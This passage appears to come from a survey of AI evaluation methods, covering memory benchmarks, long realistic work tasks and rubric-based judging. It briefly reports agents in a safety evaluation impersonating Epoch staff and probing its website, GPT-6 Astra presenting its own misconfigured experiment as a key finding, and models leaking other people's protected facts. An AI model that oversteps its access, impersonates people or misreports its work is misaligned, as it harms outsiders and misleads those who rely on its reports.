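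*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, which also requires an assistant to remember both facts about a person and ways of doing things, such as the agreed steps for posting an update to Slack. The user explains each fact or procedure once and leaves it out of later requests, and the assistant must combine them in a tool action or a finished document. Of the 360 such tasks in the test set, 303 need both kinds of memory. Programs check the actions and documents, and a judge model checks whether the assistant respected what it should have remembered.

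The agent completed 83.9% of the tool tasks when given the correct memories, 21.5% with a long history in its context, and 22.4% with the built-in memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system Qin and colleagues propose reached 37.9%, helped by training on 500 similar sessions. The same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, carried out the tasks in every condition, so these results compare memory systems, not frontier models.

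Partial credit can hide how little a system remembers. A standard retrieval system scored 26.8% on using personal facts in the tool tasks but still completed 73.5% of the steps, presumably because many steps are the same for every user. It completed only 16.1% of whole tasks, which is a better measure of memory here.

### Recall, tracking and unprompted use

Suppose a woman changes gyms in June. An assistant that can name both gyms has recalled the facts. If it can also identify her current gym, it has tracked the change. If she asks for help planning Thursday evening and it leaves time for her class at the new gym, it has used the fact without being reminded. A single "personalisation" score can mix these three abilities.

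P-ContextBench offers the most direct comparison because the same models do each kind of task on the same records. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Fact from one app (%) | Fact from two apps (%) | Current state (%) | Wider pattern (%) | Handling a request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8 | 86.0 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | 74.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
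| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.9 | 58.0 | 39.2 | 47.5 | 35.7 |

Sonnet leads the next-best model by 5.7 points on recalling a fact from one app and by 22.2 points on tracking the current state. Tracking separates the best model from the rest much more clearly than recall, where scores are already close to the ceiling. The name "tracking" is slightly misleading, because in 81% of failures on these tasks the model left out part of the current state, while it gave a wrong or outdated state in only 10%. Some of Sonnet's lead may come from writing more complete answers.

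Models have the most room to improve at handling requests, but strict scoring can make these tasks too hard to rank the models. When Brown and colleagues required full marks in all three runs, Sonnet passed 4.8% of the tasks and no other model passed more than 3.0%. Under the same rule, Sonnet passed 30.8% of the current-state tasks and no other model passed more than 5.7%.

AlpsBench reports different results for tracking, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scoring between 75% and 78% on updating a user's memories. The answer key may be limiting these scores, though Xiao and colleagues attribute the limit to the models' abilities. When two human annotators checked the same material, their lists agreed at 84% on the same measure, so a model at 78% has little room to improve. The task is also easier than finding the current state in months of records, because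 the model receives the old memories in a list and only has to revise it after one new conversation.

The four models differed far more on one test of use, which required them to ignore facts from role-play. For example, a professional who once pretended to be a student shouldn't get a student's CV. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 84% of the time, GPT-5.2 66%, DeepSeek-V3.2 35% and Gemini 3 Flash 30%. The judge model's verdicts on AlpsBench's tests of use matched human ones 83% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

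DynamicMem shows that using a fact unprompted is much harder than recalling it on request. When the form named a habit and the model had to fill in its details, the five memory systems scored between 52% and 57%. When the model got only a scene, such as a Sunday morning at 9:15 with coffee just poured, and had to supply the reminder for the user's 9:30 budget review, they scored between 5% and 10%. Some reasonable reminders may have been marked wrong, because a scene might suit more than one routine.

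Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to models failing to pick the right routine, and also trace more than 93% of all failures to what the memory system retrieved. These explanations can both be true because the system searched its records using the description of the scene, which doesn't mention a budget, so the answering model may never have seen the routine it needed to choose.

Retrieval problems explain only part of the failures on VitaBench 2.0. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents each user's true preferences, Claude models' average score rose from 46.0% to 51.2% and DeepSeek models' from 44.1% to 52.7%, but the agents still failed about half of the tasks. They often chose popular or highly rated options over ones that suited the user. They did even worse when they had to notice that information was missing and ask for it or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4% in these cases.

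Stronger models also differ in how consistently they use what they know. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each solved about 66% of VitaBench tasks at least once in four tries, but Opus solved 33.7% of tasks in all four tries, compared with 22.6% for GPT-5.

Using memory more isn't always better, though. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) studies preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as when it should ask for confirmation. Keeping notes in files helped agents choose the right behaviour, but the agents also applied preferences where they didn't belong. In AlpsBench, every memory system made GPT-4.1 mini worse at ignoring role-play. A test of memory use therefore needs cases where the right decision is not to use a remembered fact.

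### Consent, other people and tidy histories

Real records nearly always involve more than one person. WildChat's open licence lets researchers reuse its conversations, but it isn't consent from the relatives and colleagues whom users mention. Group chats are harder still, because one member can't consent for the others. CL-bench Life removed sensitive details, which reduces the privacy risk but can also remove the facts an assistant most needs, such as a diagnosis or a debt.

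Running the test also exposes the person's records, since most frontier models run only on their developers' servers. In *MEMARENA*, Zhang and Ma (2026) keep everything on local hardware and use models that anyone can download. That would suit real private records, but it rules out testing the strongest closed models.

Tests can also measure whether a model protects other people's privacy. In most benchmarks, the model reads everything everyone wrote. Zhang and Ma simulate 50 people over 15 days and give each person's assistant only the conversations that person took part in or witnessed. One person may ask another's assistant about a third person's medical appointment, and the assistant has to decide whether it may answer. When the models received the relevant evidence directly, they leaked protected facts heavily. With ordinary memory systems, they failed to find the facts, which can look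 like discretion. To tell failed retrieval from discretion, a tester should also ask the question on behalf of someone who is allowed to know the answer.

Invented people avoid the consent problem, but their lives are too neat. In DynamicMem, every change has a cause and leaves evidence. In P-ContextBench, at least two pieces of evidence support every fact. Real people drop a hobby for no reason, buy presents for others on their own accounts and make plans they never mention again. Generated histories also contain too little text for the time they cover. Zhang and Ma estimate that a person says or hears about 10,000 tokens of conversation a day, while DynamicMem's 2.2 million tokens average fewer than 5,000 a day, even with all the app data included.

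Test makers can add some of the mess found in real records. Xiu and colleagues include records that contradict each other and requests that a model can't complete without asking the user a question. But test makers can add only the kinds of disorder they think of. A better check would be to run the same models on a small set of real records from volunteers and see whether they rank in the same order as on the constructed test.

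## Building realistic multi-step work tasks

### Why fifty steps can separate what one cannot

Small differences in reliability compound over the steps of a job, as they do over repeated tries at one question. If a job takes 50 independent steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ finishes with probability $p^{50}$. That is about 60.5% at 99% per step and 36.4% at 98%, so a one-point gap on single steps becomes a gap of about 24 points on whole jobs.

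Separating two strong models with long jobs takes fewer test items than using single questions, but more steps in total. By the usual formula, a tester needs about 1,130 single questions to establish the one-point gap and only about 32 jobs to establish the 24-point gap, but those 32 jobs contain 1,600 steps. If a long job were just a string of independent short questions, it would be simpler to ask the short questions.

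Long jobs are worth the trouble because models can notice their mistakes and repair them. If $c$ is the chance that a model fixes a wrong step before it does any damage, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^n$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs a fifth of its mistakes finishes a 50-step task about 67% of the time. One that gets 98% right and repairs four fifths of its mistakes finishes about 82% of the time. The second model does worse on single questions but better on the whole task, because single questions end with the first answer and so don't measure how well a model repairs its mistakes.

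How many of its mistakes a model can repair also depends on the job. In MirrorCode, agents could keep checking their own progress, but a wrong assumption in a market study produces no error message, and the agent may build all its later work on it. The formula $p^n$ can therefore underestimate the chance of success on some jobs and overestimate it on others.

If the risk per step were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 80% would fall to 64%, then 41%, then 17%. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks to test whether AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks or improves gradually across many. They found little evidence of sudden jumps. Under the gradual pattern, success declines fairly gently as tasks get longer. Recovery from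 errors would produce a gentle decline, but so would other things. For example, a four-hour task usually differs from a one-hour task in the kind of work involved as well as the number of steps.

Long tasks can reveal large differences between models. ORGWorld tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, in which the agent's duties change and it must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 models stayed below 20%. Carbon had scored slightly higher than Fable on a single try at the elementary questions of Humanity's First Exam. With 56 days, Fable's 14.2-point lead over Carbon would have to be almost 18 points to rule out chance, so ORGWorld can't rank those two, but both are clearly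 ahead of the 13 models below 20%.

Long tasks don't necessarily separate the top models. APEX-Agents consists of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68.6%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the two-point gap between the top two models is too small to tell them apart.

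Long tasks also reveal differences in speed that hardly matter on short questions. OpenAI reported that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Someone paying for the work may value saving about 35 minutes per task more than the roughly seven-point increase in score.

### From somebody's job to a test item

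Benchmark makers first have to decide whose work to test. For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations within them. Another common starting point is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and the tasks they involve.

Next, test makers need assignments. The Remote Labor Index uses entire projects from online freelance platforms, including games, product designs, architecture and data analysis. Clients had already paid for this work, which shows that it was worth doing. Professionals can also write tasks based on their own work. This lets test makers control the difficulty and remove anything confidential, but writers who know a task is for a test tend to make it tidier than real work.

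The agent also needs the files and tools that a person would have. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, has 1,789 files across 50 simulated workplaces, or about 36 each. The agent has to find the relevant records and notice where they conflict. One client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it never mentioned that she would lose the tax break around the end of August 2027, because owners must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. A short question about the same rule would have mentioned the deadline or asked about it, whereas here the agent had to think of it.

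Test makers must then keep the surroundings the same for every model, which is hard when agents work on live websites and real accounts. In an early trial at Epoch AI, an agent was copying an article into the newsletter service Substack when its cursor hovered over the publish button. According to Epoch, it could have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Agents can affect outsiders too. Epoch's *Our latest work* records that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. A sealed copy of the software avoids these accidents and lets testers reset everything between runs, but it leaves out anything its makers didn't think to include.

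Games are much easier to control than real work. Epoch's SpireClimb has models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which each run requires a long series of decisions and the rules determine whether the player has won. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the base difficulty. At the hardest setting, it won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while the other models won almost none. The testers could make the test difficult again by changing one setting, which isn't possible with an accountant's job. The game is nearly ten years old, so they could also use its 2026 sequel to check whether models were relying on what they had read about the original. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, so prior knowledge probably doesn't explain all of its success, although that setting is easier than the original's.

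Test makers must also define what counts as a finished product, and their definition affects the score. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes an early round of expert grading in which human professionals narrowly beat the models. The models lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, rather than because they got facts wrong. With a looser definition of a finished product, they would have pulled ahead sooner.

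### Which human to compare with

Graders in that round compared each model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. This gives a human baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of perfect work. But the score is relative, so a model could win the comparison and still be too unreliable to hire. For example, it could do slightly better than the professional on 60 tasks out of 100 and make mistakes on the other 40 that any client would notice.

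The Remote Labor Index compares a model's work with the original freelancer's product, which a client accepted. It also uses the price the client paid, so results can be expressed in money as well as in number of projects. Epoch holds models to the standard it expects of its own employees, so a model can fail even if it does as well as an average applicant.

One person's attempt is also a noisy baseline. For *Slay the Spire*, Mantell and Stewart could give estimates for top players, who win about 85% of runs at the original game's hardest setting. Few professions keep records like that, and it would be expensive to have ten lawyers draft the same contract to see how much their drafts differ.

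### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx

These benchmarks all claim to test valuable work, but their best scores range from a few per cent to parity with experts.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields | 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies in 11 fields |
| Size of a task | About 7 hours of expert work on average | About 29 hours on average | Roughly $1 to $50 of model use per attempt |
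| Scoring | Experts compare the work with a professional's | Graders decide whether a client would accept it | All-or-nothing in some fields |
| Result | GPT-5.2 level with experts by early 2026 | Best agent at 2.5% at launch in 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% in November 2026 |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within weeks of each other in 2025, so newer models can't explain the contrast between their results. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes it to the content and context of the tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that GDPval's self-contained tasks leave out the work between them, such as meetings and building trust with clients. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require the agent to deliver a complete playable game or set of architectural drawings. Scale AI, which helped build the index, analysed hundreds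 of failed submissions. About 46% were below professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed.

Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index at launch, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI also reports that Manus earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had earned, or 1.2%, so weighting the projects by price instead of counting them equally roughly halves the score. The score drops because the six projects were worth about $290 each on average, compared with $600 across all the projects.

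Small counts also make progress hard to see. The Washington Post (2026) reported that newer models did better, citing Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 1.3% of the projects compared with its predecessor's 0.8%. Out of 240 projects, that is three completed instead of two. These models are now a year or more old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current agents would achieve. The newspaper also reported that a person had made one of the games for $1,485, while the researchers had Claude Sonnet make a version for less than $30. A client might accept a worse game at that price.

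GDPx, released by the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, is the newest and hardest of these tests. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain that they worked with specialist companies because, when frontier models solve a task less than 20% of the time, an expert must check that it is hard for the right reasons. They say many popular benchmarks use unfair tasks instead. Several of their partners belong to a growing industry that builds practice tasks for training AI models. They know what is difficult for current models, but a developer that buys similar tasks from them could gain an advantage on the test.

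At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. They credit the test's large headroom for its ability to separate new models. It does separate GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, which scored half as much, and a gap of that size on 206 tasks is unlikely to be chance. But GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by only 2.9 points, and a lead would have to be about 7 points to be reliable.

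Some of that headroom isn't useful yet, because nearly every model scored zero on the legal and finance tasks at launch. Kan and colleagues later published a second leaderboard with partial credit to get some information from those tasks. They also draw conclusions about individual fields, such as which model is best at chip design. But each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so solving one more moves a model's score in that field by about five points.

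Refusals also affect the results. Some developers run safety classifiers, programs that block requests on dangerous subjects, and a blocked task gets no credit. The second leaderboard therefore leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where the classifiers sometimes intervene. Kan and colleagues think either leaderboard could be considered correct, depending on whether the aim is to measure usefulness or intelligence.

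Kan and colleagues cite how well the launch ranking matched their own impressions of the models as evidence that it was right. Later in November, many users were praising Gemini 4 Neon and criticising GPT-6.2 Astra, the opposite of the GDPx order. Kan and colleagues replied that most of these users don't work on hard enough problems to notice the difference. That may be true, but it is inconsistent to count impressions as evidence only when they agree with the benchmark.

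### Should the tasks mirror the economy?

GDPval weights fields by their place in the US economy. Kan and colleagues think this is a mistake, both in GDPval and in Agents' Last Exam, another test that tries to cover many kinds of work. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the most capable models, rather than from the whole economy. They say many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. So they cover fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and AI research itself, and leave out government, real estate and insurance.

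They have a good point about ranking models, since a sample that mirrors the economy may contain mostly tasks on which frontier models tie.

But difficulty and economic importance are separate matters, and leaving out a whole sector is a crude way to get harder tasks. Tax advice is an ordinary field, yet Anna's missed deadline shows that it contains problems agents get wrong. GDPx chose finance and law for their economic value, and almost no agent scored in either. The revenue forecast could also be wrong, and a benchmark that leaves out insurance would not show it.

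A broad set of tasks is the right choice for a different purpose, studying how AI will affect work across the economy. Mertens and colleagues could distinguish gradual from sudden progress only because their tasks came from across O*NET, and a test of eleven hand-picked fields can't show how AI will affect employment in other sectors. Even a representative set of tasks may not be enough for that. Epoch AI argues that GDPval fell short as an early sign of automation because benchmarks need tasks that are clean and easy to grade, and most work is neither. Kan and colleagues object that OpenAI designed the tasks before agents were in common use. GDPval remains the most widely reported general test of office work, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the firm's own version among the additional tests that don't count towards the main index.

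### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch gave up some rigour to test models on work its staff actually do. In February 2026, researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks, mostly from his own job, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to do it.

Ho asked Claude Code to rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. It produced a working site, but many of its forecasts were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data, but after two rounds of feedback with around forty comments, Ho would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. Ho gave each task a 5% or 10% chance that AI could do it by the end of 2026.

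Epoch expanded the idea because one researcher's judgments of three tasks are only anecdotal evidence. In October, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt per task with no human help.

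Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did best on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined work. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, the models earned credit for proposing promising research directions, but turning those into experiments that someone could run was harder.

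GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is the most instructive failure. Astra had to test other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. That is an ordinary mistake, and a careful researcher would have noticed the empty results, raised the limit and started again. Astra instead reported the empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the formula above, the problem was the low $c$.

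Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked it for a new one. Its chart was too crowded with information to communicate anything well, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment made a clean, simple one. Both charts might have received full marks if graders had checked only whether the data was correct.

Epoch ran another round of tests in November on six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff graded the work by hand, and Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. This is some of the best evidence that realistic work can separate models that conventional tests can't, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a margin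 of error of about 17 points, as large as the gap Hong reported.

No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings.

The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This makes it risky to use them to grade such tasks. It also limits how much they can improve by reviewing their own drafts, since a model that rates its crowded chart above a designer's better one is unlikely to fix it.

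Epoch removed one task, a basic chart-making exercise, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing mastered tasks is a sensible way to keep a test useful, and in this case it also connects the result to a decision that people really made. But if Epoch keeps doing this, the remaining tasks will always be those that models fail, and the average score can stay at 65% while AI takes over more and more of the work. Readers therefore need to know the number of tasks removed as well as the score.

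### What realism costs

Realistic tests take a lot of money and expert time to build and run. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. One Useful Thing describes a comparison in which graders needed about an hour per question. At that rate, grading a set of 100 tasks would take about 100 hours of professional time for each new model. Model judges would be cheaper, but they have their own problems.

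Realistic multi-step tasks take a lot of work to build, which keeps the tests small. For *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) built 40 complete projects, each with its own grading criteria, and automated the grading. If each project counted only as a pass or a fail, two models that pass about half of them would have to differ by about 22 percentage points before a tester could rule out chance. Partial credit gives more information per project, but less than the number of criteria suggests, because criteria within a project tend to fail together.

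Repeating the runs would reduce some of the noise if the test environment stayed the same, but the live web keeps changing. When Claude got stuck on the Google Docs task and Ho restarted it, Claude did worse, switching from copying blocks of text to reading the page one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas also got stuck at first but worked on a second try. Some of that variation is randomness in the agents, but websites also change their layout, search results change and services have outages. A model tested in November may face a slightly different task from the one its predecessor faced in October, and nobody can go back and give the predecessor the new version.

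The hardest part of building a realistic task is supplying the unstated knowledge it depends on. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke argues that useful tests of real problems are difficult to write because these problems need an enormous amount of context. Test makers can get around this by using solved problems from open-source software, where the context is public. But open-source work differs from most programming, and each set of problems covers only a small part of it. SWE-bench, for example, uses only Python.

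Goedecke's alternative is to give a new model the problems you are already working on and compare its solutions with yours. All the context is then real, and you know the problems well enough to judge the answers. But you have to do the work yourself each time. Goedecke says GPT-5 was received very negatively at first, and that it took about three months to become clear that it was a strong model for agentic work.

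This argument is stronger against tests presented as covering a whole profession than against tests that compare models. When two models receive the same incomplete context, the better one may still do more with it. Epoch's new-employee setup is a reasonable compromise, since people start jobs without knowing everything. But new employees ask questions and learn over the following weeks, and a model with one attempt and no human help can do neither. If a task depends on something only experienced staff know, every model will fail it, and the result won't show which is better.

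Goedecke's method also has no controls. One programmer's problems from one month are a tiny sample, and the next model will get different problems. Ho suggests having many people in different fields try AI on their own tasks. If they saved those tasks and repeated them with each new model, the result would be something between Goedecke's private trials and a formal benchmark, with context supplied by people who already know it.

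## Scoring open-ended work with rubrics and judges

A program can check whether a model listed the right nodes in a graph, but not whether the model's tax advice would help the client. Most recent benchmarks for this kind of work use a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer to one task, and a judge that decides whether each answer meets them.

### Writing a rubric

In the tax case from the previous section, Anna asks which of two dates would be better for selling the condo she has moved out of. An expert writing the rubric would begin with what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid. A first draft might include "explains the tax consequences correctly". Two graders could easily disagree about that when an answer gets one consequence right and leaves out another, so the expert splits it into statements a grader can check: the answer says that Anna keeps her tax break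 on either date, it says that she loses the break around the end of August 2027, and it doesn't say that she has already lost the break by moving out.

The criteria in CL-bench, the larger predecessor of *CL-bench Life*, mostly follow this pattern. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes their form as "must include", "must not include" or "must be formatted as". A good criterion also contains the fact it tests, so the judge doesn't have to know it. For example, one in CL-bench requires the response to give the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* as either $447 million net or $533 million gross.

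Judges apply yes-or-no criteria more consistently than finer scales. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports, compared model judges with human graders using macro-F1, which averages the $F_1$ scores for each possible verdict so that a judge can't do well by always giving the most common one. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when the judge could also give partial credit. Some of that drop is expected, because three options leave more ways to disagree. But *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a model's ten-point scores fell into only three groups that matched real differences in human scores.

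The expert then assigns a weight to each criterion, because missing the deadline would hurt Anna far more than a clumsy opening paragraph. HealthBench, a test of medical chat, weights each of its 48,562 distinct criteria. Some weights are negative, so an answer that meets those criteria loses points.

The last step is to try the rubric on real answers. A criterion that every answer meets won't separate models, one that fails a correct answer is too narrow, and one on which graders disagree is probably too vague. Rewording a vague criterion can make graders agree more without making their scores more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which several model judges disagreed most. On a set of rated summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably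 change. Only people who know what a criterion is meant to measure can tell whether a new wording is better.

### From criteria to a score

Suppose Anna's rubric has four criteria: the answer says that both dates keep the tax break (weight 3), gives the August 2027 deadline (weight 5), explains that the gain counts in the tax year of the sale (weight 1), and opens with a direct recommendation (weight 1). Answer A meets every criterion except the deadline, and Answer B meets only the first two.

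| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 75% | 50% |
| Weighted sum | 50% | 80% |
| Weighted sum, but zero without the deadline | 0% | 80% |
| Credit only if all are met | 0% | 0% |

The same two answers can rank in either order or tie, depending on the scoring rule. Counting the criteria each answer meets rewards A for two minor points. Weighting the criteria corrects that, but the weights are one expert's opinion, and many small criteria can still outweigh a serious omission. Making a criterion required prevents this. The all-or-nothing rule is easy to explain and avoids arguments about weights, but here it hides the difference that matters to Anna.

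The choice of scoring rule also changes how real models rank. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completely solved 37.8% of tasks in the Claude Code harness, compared with 33.7% for GPT-5.5. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 led 59.7% to 51.3%. The complete-solution rates are more relevant to someone who wants finished work, while the partial-credit scores suit someone who plans to finish it by hand.

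Partial credit can separate models more clearly even when their ranking stays the same. On *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of conflicts between computer-using agents, Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 12.0%. Their mean scores, which include partial credit, were 64.2% and 48.7%. The gap between the two models was about six times the combined margin of error on pass rate and almost nine times on mean score. Neither measure separated Opus 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which trailed it by less than one percentage point on both.

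### CL-bench and the cost of a strict rule

CL-bench, which came out in February 2026, uses the all-or-nothing rule on an unusually large scale. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models could hardly have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone service. The experts added 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. According to *ContextGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of tasks without the context.

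GPT-5.1 is also the judge. It is given the tested model's final answer but not its reasoning, and marks each criterion yes or no. A task counts as solved only if every verdict is yes, and the headline score is the share of tasks solved, as Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page confirms. In February, GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 23.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.1%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%.

These scores make the models look worse than they are because, as on GDP.pdf, small failure rates compound across a task's criteria. The average task here has 16.6. If the criteria are independent, a model that meets each one 90% of the time would solve about 17% of tasks of average length, and one that meets each 95% of the time would solve about 43%. At 92%, a model would score close to GPT-5.1's 23.7%.

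Independence is only an illustrative assumption, and it is surely false here, because a model that misunderstands a context will fail several criteria at once. Suppose a model meets 90% of criteria overall, but all its misses fall in half of the tasks, where it meets 80%. It then solves about 51% of tasks rather than 17%. We therefore can't infer from the headline score what share of the criteria a model met.

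One failure in CL-bench shows why a strict rule can still be reasonable. A user of the drone service demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use it, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four criteria, but half marks would be too generous because nobody could legally fly the plan.

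The strict rule also magnifies mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to an average task passes only about 72% of the time. Faulty criteria have a similar effect. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 specification items in CL-bench against the text the model receives and found a basis for 95.5% of them. Only 70 had no basis, and most of the others without a confirmed basis were too short to judge. But if those 70 fall in different tasks, a model could pass nearly 4% of the benchmark's tasks only by a lucky guess.

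GPT-5.1's first place is less certain than it looks in the table. It leads Opus 4.5 by 2.6 points, almost exactly the gap the usual formula requires for statistical significance, and tasks that share a context aren't fully independent evidence. GPT-5.1 also graded the test. Its successor, GPT-5.2, scored only 18.1%, a large enough drop that it is unlikely to be chance.

The best newer result is 28.1%, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026). Its method has GPT-5.1 work out a specification from the context, write an answer, look for flaws in it and fix them. The prompts also include examples in the style of the rubrics, so part of the gain may come from showing the model what graders look for. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the figure doesn't show how well current frontier models would do.

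### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge can skip the rubric and decide which of two answers is better. This produces a pile of wins and losses, which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a scale. Each model $i$ gets a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that $A$ beats $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_A-\theta_B))}$$

This is the curve from item response theory with an opponent in place of the question. A computer finds the strengths that best explain all the recorded results. Only differences between strengths matter, so one model's strength can be set to zero.

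The scale allows predictions for pairs of models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C 70% of the time, its odds are 2.33 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of 3.5 to 1 for A against C, or about a 78% chance of winning. This assumes that one number describes each model's strength. The prediction fails if, for example, B is strong on exactly the tasks where C is weak, and A isn't much better than C on those tasks.

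Pairwise comparison separates models better than a rubric when both answers meet every criterion but one is clearly better. A judge who saw Epoch's clean chart beside Fable 5.1's crowded one could easily choose between them. Judging answers one at a time makes such differences harder to see. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that model judges give generous ratings that cluster together because most answers look strong in isolation.

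Small leads still take many comparisons to confirm. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* page describes a blind test in which 163 of the company's experts rated models' outputs on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 beat GLM 5.3 on 95 tasks, tied on 26 and lost on 82. Leaving out ties, a lead of 13 wins in 177 comparisons is well within what chance could produce, as is Hy4's lead of 104 wins to 83 over Kimi K3. At the same win and loss rates, Tencent would have needed about 820 tasks to show that Hy4 was ahead of GLM.

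A win also doesn't show how much better an answer was, or whether it was any good. A model whose answers are always slightly tidier could win every comparison and appear far ahead on the Bradley–Terry scale. This is most likely when the judge can't check the content. A judge who has two plausible legal memos and no time to look up the cases will tend to prefer the clearer, longer or more confident one. A rubric that names the controlling case gives the judge specific content to check.

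### How closely model judges agree with experts

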